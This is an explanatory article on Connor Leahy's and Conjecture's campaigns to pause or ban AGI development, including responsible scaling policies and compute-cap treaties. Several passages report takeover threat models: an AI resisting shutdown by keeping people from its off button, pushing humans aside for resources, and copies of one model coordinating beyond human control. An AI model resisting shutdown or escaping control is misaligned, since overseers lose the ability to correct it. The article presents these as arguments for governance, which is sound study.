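# Connor Leahy and Conjecture's calls to pause or halt AGI development

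## Conjecture and the March 2023 pause letter

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who argues that companies should stop trying to build AI systems more capable than people. From 2022 to 2026 he ran Conjecture, a London company that worked on keeping such systems under control. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training their most powerful models. Over the next three years he and his colleagues asked for more: a stop with no end date, legal limits on the computing power used for AI, and finally a ban on the most capable systems. He now pursues that ban at the nonprofit ControlAI, whose short biography, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as US Executive Director.

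Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations per second complete about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

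### From GPT-2 to Conjecture

Leahy became alarmed about AI in 2019, when he was a student at the Technical University of Munich. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had just announced GPT-2, a program that generates text by predicting one word at a time, but initially withheld the full version. Leahy built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model. In a January 2024 TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, he recalled running GPT-2 on his laptop at a hackathon. The output was barely coherent, but he saw in it "a spark of generality" that earlier AI systems had lacked.

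In July 2020, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao as an online community of volunteers who set out to reproduce GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. They released a training dataset called the Pile, then released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, all models that anyone could download. GPT-J was the largest open model of its type when it was released.

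Conjecture took the opposite approach to publication. In April 2022, Conjecture (2022) announced its founding by Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour. It said it would keep its research private by default and release work only after an internal review, because published results might help others build dangerous systems. It would be a for-profit company that sold products, which the founders thought was the quickest way to raise money for alignment research. The investors included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, but the founders kept complete control.

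Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out the company's main research direction by early 2023, which was to build AI systems that solve problems in human-like steps that people can inspect, so that developers can predict and limit what the systems can do. Conjecture expected this route to AGI to be slower than scaling up opaque neural networks but much safer, and presented it as a step towards alignment, not a full solution.

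### The terms of the letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, other experts, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The Institute says everyone else first learned of the letter when asked to sign it, and nothing in its account indicates that Leahy helped draft it.

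The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter's date. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers could keep making them more accurate, interpretable and robust.

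The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but they did not say who would verify it. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which other outside experts would then audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories did not say how long a moratorium would last or what would end it.

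On the day the news broke, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter also did not define "more powerful". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers regard the total compute of a training run as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The FAQ did not specify the threshold, and outsiders could not have worked one out from the letter's comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute that model took.

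The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public heard of it a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, and Kahn reported more than 1,100 names that morning. The Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the total eventually passed 30,000. These totals deserve some caution because somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added people who had never signed. In the *FLI open letter* thread on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, one commenter warned that people could submit false names through the form. The Institute later tightened its checks but vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

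Those prominent signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were also on the Institute's list. Nobody on it came from OpenAI or Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, though these were two of the companies with the most to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful to debate different approaches to safety, but made no commitment.

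### What Leahy said when he signed

Leahy told Fox News that week that the risk was human extinction, and that the developers of these models had said so. He cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had earlier described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Leahy said a small group of people was building systems faster than anyone could learn to understand them, and that larger systems would be harder to control. He wanted to pause the larger experiments and redirect effort towards "reliable, bounded AI systems". On 29 March, the technology news site Sifted used the quote "We are super, super fucked" in the headline of its profile of him.

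Conjecture was also trying to build and sell what could fairly be called "reliable, bounded AI systems", and a pause at the frontier would have given its slower method time to catch up. Leahy therefore had a commercial interest in the pause when he signed the letter, though that does not make his argument wrong, and his worry predated the company by several years.

Leahy gave the argument at length in June, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast conversation with Spencer Greenberg. He argued that people control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, and that companies are on course to build machines more intelligent than people. Whatever goal such a machine has, it will do better with more resources and less interference. It therefore has a reason to push people aside, even without malice, much as dam builders flood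 an ant colony. Switching it off may not work, since even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off button: it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Developers also cannot look inside a system to check what it is aiming at, because they train neural networks rather than write them line by line, and nobody can yet interpret the billions of numbers that result.

Greenberg's best objection was that people also pursue goals, but an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world for a medal. Human drives, he argued, compete with and restrain one another. Leahy agreed, but replied that nobody knows how to build such restraints into a machine. Because developers train AI systems to get the best score, he expected them to resemble speedrunners, who spend years shaving seconds off video-game records. He granted that a "lazy" AI might be possible. Much of his case depends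 on training producing the other kind, and he supported that claim with analogies, not experiments.

Leahy did not tell Fox News that six months would be enough, and the letter did not come up in the podcast. But he told Greenberg that he did not know how to build an aligned system or even where to start. He also guessed that the world's greatest physicists might need ten years to understand neural networks, even if they all switched fields. On those estimates, a six-month pause could allow time to organise but not much else. By then he already wanted governments to shut down AGI development.

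### The survey of Conjecture's staff

Leahy's employees were nearly as worried. Maris Sala ran an internal survey in April 2023, which Conjecture (2023) published in May. Twenty-three people from different teams replied; the company did not say how many it employed. Sala first asked for the probability that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", then for the probability of the same outcome from AI for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

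| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control | 22 | 70% | 59% | Nobody below 10% |
| Catastrophe from AI for any reason | 22 | 80% | 71% | Nobody below 10% |
| Year AGI arrives | 18 | Not stated | Not stated | Most answers were 2030 or 2035 |

For both risk questions, the mean was about ten points below the median, so a minority gave much lower estimates than their colleagues. Sala listed several weaknesses. The risk questions had no time limit. Respondents were also asked to account for safety work, including their own, so their estimates without it would presumably have been higher. Staff had probably anchored their AGI forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the users' median was 2031 at the time.

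AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published AI researchers, put similar questions to a far larger group in 2023. The median answer was about 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, with one version of the question reaching 10%. Conjecture's staff were thus some fourteen times as pessimistic about loss of control as the wider field was about AI in general. Selection can explain much of this gap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Conjecture internal survey*, recalled that Leahy himself stood at around 90% and had founded the company for a world in which AGI came soon. People who join such a company tend to agree with its leader, so the results would look much the same whether the danger was large or small. The commenter added that the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. Conjecture's survey does establish that Leahy's own researchers shared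 his public alarm.

### Objections, replies and the result

Some critics thought the signatories feared the wrong thing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the letter added to the hype about AI. She saw the harms as concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment. The letter's first reference for the "profound risks" of AI was a paper she co-wrote, and she objected that the paper had never been about AI that was too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the real damage to come from the mistakes of existing models as companies connected them to the internet, and suspected that the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. The Institute answered that present harms also mattered and that it had long supported rules against them. On hype, it conceded that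 it might be wrong about AGI coming soon, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open which problem should get scarce political attention first, and this was much of what the critics were asking.

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already helping in education, health care and food, and that no pause could work without government enforcement, which would set a terrible precedent. Others worried that foreign competitors would catch up. The Institute replied that six months was too short for that, but admitted that the governance work the pause was meant to make room for would "undoubtedly" take longer. These answers are in tension, because a pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up would end before the work was done, and a longer one would need some way to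 restrain the rivals too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticized the letter for asking for too little and wanted an indefinite stop.

No laboratory paused. In April, Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Nobody had been assigned to check whether companies had paused, which mattered because outsiders cannot tell a company that has agreed to stop from one that is between large training runs. In May, Leahy also signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It did not call for a pause or halt, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too.

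In its FAQs, the Institute guessed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and it hoped that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. It cited the precedent of biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments before agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and was racing to sell products. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the Institute's president, said it had failed because of competition. He said executives had told him privately that they wanted to pause, but no company could do it alone.

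## From a pause to a halt: the break with other alignment groups

In October 2023, Leahy's colleagues argued that if no company would stop alone, governments would have to make all of them stop together. In *Taking control*, Andrea Miotti, who worked at both ControlAI and Conjecture, and Akash Wasil, who worked at ControlAI, rejected voluntary commitments from AI companies as "inappropriate and insufficient" (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). They wanted a global cap on training compute, a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI, and a rule that developers show their risks to be acceptable before running critical experiments. They made this case shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. When London Futurists interviewed Leahy before the summit, in *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy*, the hosts introduced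 him as one of the hundred or so people who would attend.

Many people who shared Leahy's fears preferred a milder proposal, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). Under an RSP, a developer commits to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Much of the idea came from Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The center's testing team, ARC Evals, promoted RSPs and later became a separate organisation, METR. Anthropic had already adopted an RSP.

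### How a responsible scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the procedure. A developer first lists the dangerous capabilities that its current protections could not handle, then tests its models for early signs of them. If a model crosses a limit and the developer cannot improve its protections quickly, it pauses further capability work until it can. Outsiders need some way to check that the developer is keeping its commitments.

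One of METR's examples was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. Its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer couldn't reliably control use, it would have to keep the model out of service, even inside the company. If its security was poor, it would have to lock down the weights as best it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security improved. METR thought that some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require advances in basic science before anyone could handle them. An RSP might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

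In principle, an RSP can lead to a halt, but it lets a developer continue until a test finds danger. A halt would stop everyone until someone showed that continuing was safe. An RSP therefore works only if its tests detect danger, and METR admitted that the science of testing was very new and might never catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. This condition is unusually candid, but the clause also lets developers override the policy because of competition when the danger is greatest, and competition had already defeated the March pause.

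### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Leahy attacked RSPs in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an October 2023 essay he wrote with Conjecture's co-founder Gabriel Alfour. The essay began with an argument that Leahy and Alfour said they had heard from alignment researchers, investors and politicians. In their account, these people said that it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but that it wouldn't, so they would argue for something feasible. Since an extreme proposal would damage their credibility, they would be careful about what they said in public, without telling outright lies.

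Leahy and Alfour called this lying anyway. By their definition, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive. They said many people in AI safety privately believed that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that "if we don't, there's more than a 10% chance we all die". But these people supported RSPs much more loudly. As a result, when Leahy and Alfour asked for a stop, people told them that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. AI companies used the same point against them.

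They called Christiano's "the loudest silence" and said companies were using his RSPs to "safety-wash" scaling, that is, to make it look safe. They also said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Among those who had openly called for a stop, they singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

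The accusation came with a decent argument about coordination. Anyone who speaks frankly loses some influence, so people stay quiet, and their silence makes frankness look eccentric. Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to break the pattern with a joint press release saying that AGI progress should stop. Safety staff at the laboratories would then repeat the message, followed by their bosses. This could work even if nobody had lied, but only if enough people privately agreed. The only evidence Leahy and Alfour offered of such agreement was their own conversations with people they did not name.

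A commenter on the essay supplied better evidence about the heads of the companies. Sam Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted this to him and turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that job losses were not Altman's worst fear. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world" without mentioning extinction. Amodei had implied in a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, but according to the same commenter, he did not say so in his Senate testimony. Both cases fit the charge of reticence, but they don't show that either man privately wanted a halt.

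### What the critics answered

Christiano had published his views by the time most people read the essay. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly more than RSPs. But he wrote that the world was not united behind that aim, and that the current risk was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting danger. He had drafted the post a week earlier because several people had asked for his views. In a reply to Leahy and Alfour, he said he did not think he had ever hidden his opinions.

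Leahy and Alfour were thus right about what Christiano thought an ideal world would do, and he met their demand that people say so publicly. But he backed RSPs instead, arguing that they would give regulators working practices to build on and get people used to the idea that serious precautions can be necessary. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought RSPs made regulation harder. Both sides had only impressions to go on. Leahy and Alfour had seen RSPs used as an argument against a stop, while Christiano's contacts in policy expected them to help.

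Their estimates of risk differed too. Christiano thought a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, and conceded that people might still object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". A tenfold cut to the 70% median estimate among Conjecture's staff would leave 7%, a risk few people would accept from any other industry. One reader of Christiano's post found the tenfold figure "wild", because so much depends on how difficult the underlying problem is. If alignment is very hard, testing will not make it easier, and an RSP will help only if the tests trigger a stop in time.

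Another critic thought that well-made RSPs, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%, partly because they would stop development where that appeared necessary. This directly answers the charge of lying, because someone who believes it does not believe that everyone faces a greater than 10% chance of death unless AGI progress stops now, and so is not hiding that belief. Another reader noticed that Leahy and Alfour's sentence was ambiguous, since "if we don't" could mean failing to stop today or never stopping at all. No one properly answered a commenter who asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the laboratories' safety teams really held the view that the essay attributed to them, and who worried that the essay would lead people to treat genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty.

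Others objected to the word "lying". One wrote that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. One of the essay's two authors responded in *On lies and liars*, which defined a lie as "anti-information", or any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. This covers omissions and even accidents, and the author allowed that honest people can lie consistently by repeating their group's convenient arguments. The definition is coherent, but it requires no motive, so it undercuts the original accusation of "lying for personal gain". The author acknowledged that it could apply to members of any group. That would include Conjecture's staff, who had strong views of their own.

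The essay's tone did some damage. One reader, friendly with many of the groups it criticised, called it misleading and needlessly adversarial. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a discussion on LessWrong, agreed that people who kept their beliefs to themselves made it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was "off". She had once had a complaint similar to the essay's, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. Another critic pointed out that Leahy regularly quoted the laboratories' chief executives on the danger of AI, so their warnings had made his job easier. One commenter defended him by citing the radical flank effect, in which an uncompromising group makes moderate demands look more reasonable, though such an effect would have helped RSPs more than a halt.

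Still, some people became more explicit about their views. One commenter said they would press a button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, though they saw little need to make others say the same. Holden Karnofsky, an RSP supporter who worked at Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, wrote *We're not ready* because people had been asking him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. On 26 October, after feedback from readers, METR revised its page to say that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". The revised version does not contain the words "pragmatic middle ground", and a footnote mentions readers' worry that METR would seem to regard conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause.

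Leahy and Alfour were also right that the public did not know what researchers thought. As late as September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

### Who wanted to stop what

The groups agreed more about the dangers than about what to demand. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. By Christiano's account, specified test results would move the company to ASL-3, where its security should make criminals unlikely to steal the model weights and make theft expensive even for states. Before scaling past ASL-3, the company had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and the tests for it, with its board's approval. PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded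 in the Netherlands in May 2023, wanted governments to act first.

| Group or authors | What would stop | When | What would let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, June 2023 | Development of superintelligence | At once | A solution to alignment |
| Leahy and Alfour, October 2023 | All AGI progress | At once | No test given; the goal was a world in which humanity's existence is not at risk |
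| Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI | AGI development | At once | No end date |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, worldwide | At once | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| METR, then ARC Evals | Scaling or deployment by the developer concerned | When tests find capabilities that its protections cannot handle | Better protections |
| Anthropic | Its own scaling past a safety level | When it lacks the protections or the tests for the next level | Putting them in place, with board approval for changes to the policy |

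Christiano's position fell between these camps. He supported a global pause in principle but had doubts about one that covered only large training runs in the West. He thought chips would keep piling up during such a pause, letting developers catch up quickly once it ended, and that some work would move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter replied that AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for such a hardware-driven surge. Christiano's objection was to a partial pause, however, and the people calling for a halt mostly wanted a global one. Their main disagreement with him was over whether a global halt was possible. Christiano took the lack of political support as a reason to work on something else, a choice that Leahy and Alfour thought was partly why support was lacking when people like him made it.

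### An investor-funded company that wanted a ban

Conjecture faced questions about its own candour four months before it accused others of lying. In June 2023 two anonymous writers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with donors and researchers concerned about AI risk. They judged Conjecture's research weak and advised people to work at most other safety organisations instead. An experienced researcher had told them that Leahy said he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. If that is accurate, Leahy came close to being the kind of person *On lies and liars* warns against trusting, someone who says different things to different people. However, the critics would not identify their sources, so Conjecture had little chance to rebut the story.

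The critics' financial argument relied less on anonymous testimony. Conjecture had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, who owned around a third of the company. The critics estimated that a third of the staff worked on products. The one product already on sale, a transcription service called Verbalize, had several competitors. They argued that if Conjecture developed a successful product, a rival could copy it using a stronger model from a company such as OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train a frontier model or pay a frontier developer for access, and either would contribute to the race it wanted to end. The critics suggested that control should pass from the founders to an independent board once the company reached a certain size.

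They saw a precedent in EleutherAI, whose open models were meant to help safety research. EleutherAI had supplied much of the initial team for Stability AI, which later raised $100 million. They thought EleutherAI had mostly failed at safety and ended up accelerating AI. But they praised Leahy's public advocacy and considered Conjecture's contribution to the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

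Conjecture's executives called the article a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, though they agreed that their research output had been weak. They said the critics were blaming the wrong companies. In their view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and anyone who cared about the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence". Conjecture as a company was therefore already calling for a ban in June 2023, well before Leahy's campaign. The critics replied that other laboratories' faults did not resolve their concerns about Conjecture.

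The critics had a point, because Conjecture never said what it would do if its investors' returns came to depend on a more powerful model. But a company can sell AI products and still want a ban on superintelligence, since a transcription service would remain legal under such a ban. The conflict would have become serious only if Conjecture had needed to build frontier models to survive. One commenter asked how outsiders could know that the investors did not care about safety. Another replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists had a profit motive.

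### The Compendium

In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, a long statement of their worldview for readers with no background in AI. All five signed as individuals. *The Compendium* argued from the beginning that the danger was real, which the 2023 essay had largely taken for granted.

They began with the race to AGI. AI progress, they argued, depends more on money and computing power than on new insights, so whoever has enough of both can keep going. They said that ideologically motivated people were driving companies towards AGI with the backing of Big Tech, and that governments would soon join in. Since nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could show where progress will end, they thought it sensible to go by the observed trend of machines overtaking people at one task after another. They argued that once AI can do everything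 a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research, and will then improve quickly to superintelligence and beyond, until people are powerless to control it. The rest of the argument was the one Leahy had given Greenberg, except that the example was the species humans have wiped out instead of the ant colony.

To live safely alongside such systems, people would need Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars. The authors suspected there was not enough time. They thought current safety research was not on track, and that the companies in the race had co-opted many of the efforts to restrain them. They concluded that humanity must oppose the race and build global institutions that could govern the technology.

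The weakest step in the argument is from very capable AI to AI that nobody can control. It relies heavily on a comparison with extinct species, and readers pointed out that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since people have created nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. One reader noted that generals have the force to overthrow most governments and usually do not. The reply was that a coup needs many separate people to trust one another, whereas millions of copies of one AI model would have nearly the same goals and could coordinate far more easily. That is a good answer if the goals are bad, but the dispute is about whether developers can give AI acceptable goals.

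Leahy and his co-authors compared people checking the research of advanced AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. A sceptical reader expected a much smaller gap at each stage, like smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones who have to show their work in progress. The RSP dispute involved the same disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. If AI improves in small steps, developers may be able to test each model and stop in time. If it leaps ahead once it can do its own research, a model's passing every test would reveal little about its successor. In their summary, Leahy and his co-authors assert that the leap will be quick but don't show why. They don't need to be certain of it to justify a halt, though, because even a modest chance of extinction would be a strong reason to stop.

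Their advice to readers was less ambitious than their warning. One commenter observed that the document went from describing the most important issue in the world to suggesting that readers post on Twitter and talk to friends. An author replied that they had cut a closing section on how such efforts would together prevent extinction because they could not get it right before their deadline. Readers had to turn to *A Narrow Path*, a separate plan from ControlAI, to learn how governments could enforce a stop.

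## How a halt would be enforced: compute limits and treaties

To enforce the halt Leahy wanted, a government would need to identify a dangerous model before its training finished. Testing a finished model comes too late, and the tests are also unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a test can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every way an AI system might cause harm. The compute a training run will use is much easier to work out in advance.

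Large runs are also hard to hide because they take thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how large their customers' runs are. Algorithms and data leave no comparable record. But compute measures danger only indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds based on capabilities can be tied to risk more directly.

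### The compute-cap treaty

Most of the detailed plans came from Leahy's colleague Andrea Miotti. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted an agreement that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The paper lists him as its only author, affiliated with Conjecture, though Scholefield and colleagues also credit Akash Wasil.

The draft sets two compute limits. Above the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, anyone developing or using an AI system would have to show that they were following safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would have to ban the system for armed forces as well as companies. Developers below the lower limit would not need these safeguards, but they would still have to report evidence of dangerous capabilities, and any country could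 add its own rules.

A rule of thumb helps to show what these limits would allow:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change during training.

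In 2023 Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. A year later Meta trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the cap. Regulators who looked only at parameter counts would have missed the difference. They would also need to monitor continuously, because a cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach the cap in less than twelve days.

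Under the draft, governments would report where they keep large stocks of advanced chips and accept checks on how people use them. They would also rehearse emergency shutdowns. Miotti and Wasil suggested that a government could have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes as practice. But the draft postpones the hardest part of verification, since governments promise only to negotiate "in good faith" over independent inspections and an agency to enforce the treaty. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto action against themselves.

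The draft also counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so read literally, the cap would miss many of the biggest runs. If the cap did cover them, the draft would go further than its summary suggests, because it bans possessing and using models above the limit as well as building them. Anyone who had downloaded the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have to delete it. The draft also bans AGI and superintelligence at any level of compute, and regulators could enforce that only by judging capabilities after all.

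Between the two thresholds, Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to give positive evidence of safety before they built anything. They took this approach from nuclear power, where a regulator sets a maximum risk and the operator has to show that the plant stays below it. They conceded that AI experts do not know how to show this for AI. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse everyone, making the effective cap 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the official one. The treaty's looser list of safeguards would avoid this, but a developer could follow every procedure on it and still build something unsafe.

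Miotti and Wasil chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT and most AI development needs far less. They also thought AGI might be close, which they saw as a reason for caution, but they had no way to calculate where danger begins. Their limit is one hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, which regulates developers who train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP but does not forbid their models (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

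They hoped that one major country would adopt a national cap first and that most of the leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit. That deadline passed in November 2024 without a treaty.

### One laboratory for the whole world

The MAGIC paper of October 2023 made one exception to the cap by proposing that a single international laboratory do all AI development above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti, who again gave Conjecture as his affiliation, wrote it with Jason Hausenloy of UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore, and Claire Dennis of Princeton University. The three contributed equally, so the plan was their joint proposal rather than Conjecture's as a company.

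MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If that worked, it would move slowly to stronger models; otherwise it would stop and wait for new ideas. The laboratory would keep its systems off the internet, its scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with narrow systems for science and medicine. They would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-member countries.

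Leahy had called for all AGI progress to stop. Under MAGIC, it would stop everywhere except at one well-funded laboratory, which would continue towards AGI with more care. Hausenloy and colleagues mentioned cognitive emulation, Conjecture's own line of research, as one of the safer methods. They admitted that such methods could not compete with opaque models given more compute. If the safer methods work, this is a good reason to restrain development of the opaque models, though Conjecture stood to gain from that restraint, as it had stood to gain from the March pause.

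They also acknowledged that several laboratories with different ideas might solve safety problems faster than one, so they were willing to consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Another weakness they acknowledged was that MAGIC's researchers might discover how to get the same ability from a smaller neural network. If that discovery leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models much more powerful. They explicitly did not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

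### Better algorithms and compute spent after training

Both proposals would lower the cap over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer under a fixed cap could build a system that would have needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute at the start. If the halving time is eight months, that factor reaches 2^4.5, or about 23, after three years. A developer who obeyed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could then build what would once have taken 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep abilities where they were, regulators would have to cut the cap to about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. At the same rate, the cap would fall to the original Danger Threshold in less than seven years.

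*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a historical estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, brought about two years' worth of progress by itself. These figures date from 2024, and if progress sped up so that the compute required halved every four months, the three-year factor would be about 500.

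Miotti's draft provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given result halves every four months, the same compute would become eight times as productive between annual meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have argued for revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even then, governments would need to know how far algorithms had advanced, including inside companies that keep their methods secret. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concluded that a compute limit would not pause AI development even if governments set it below current levels, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A cap that is never lowered can therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

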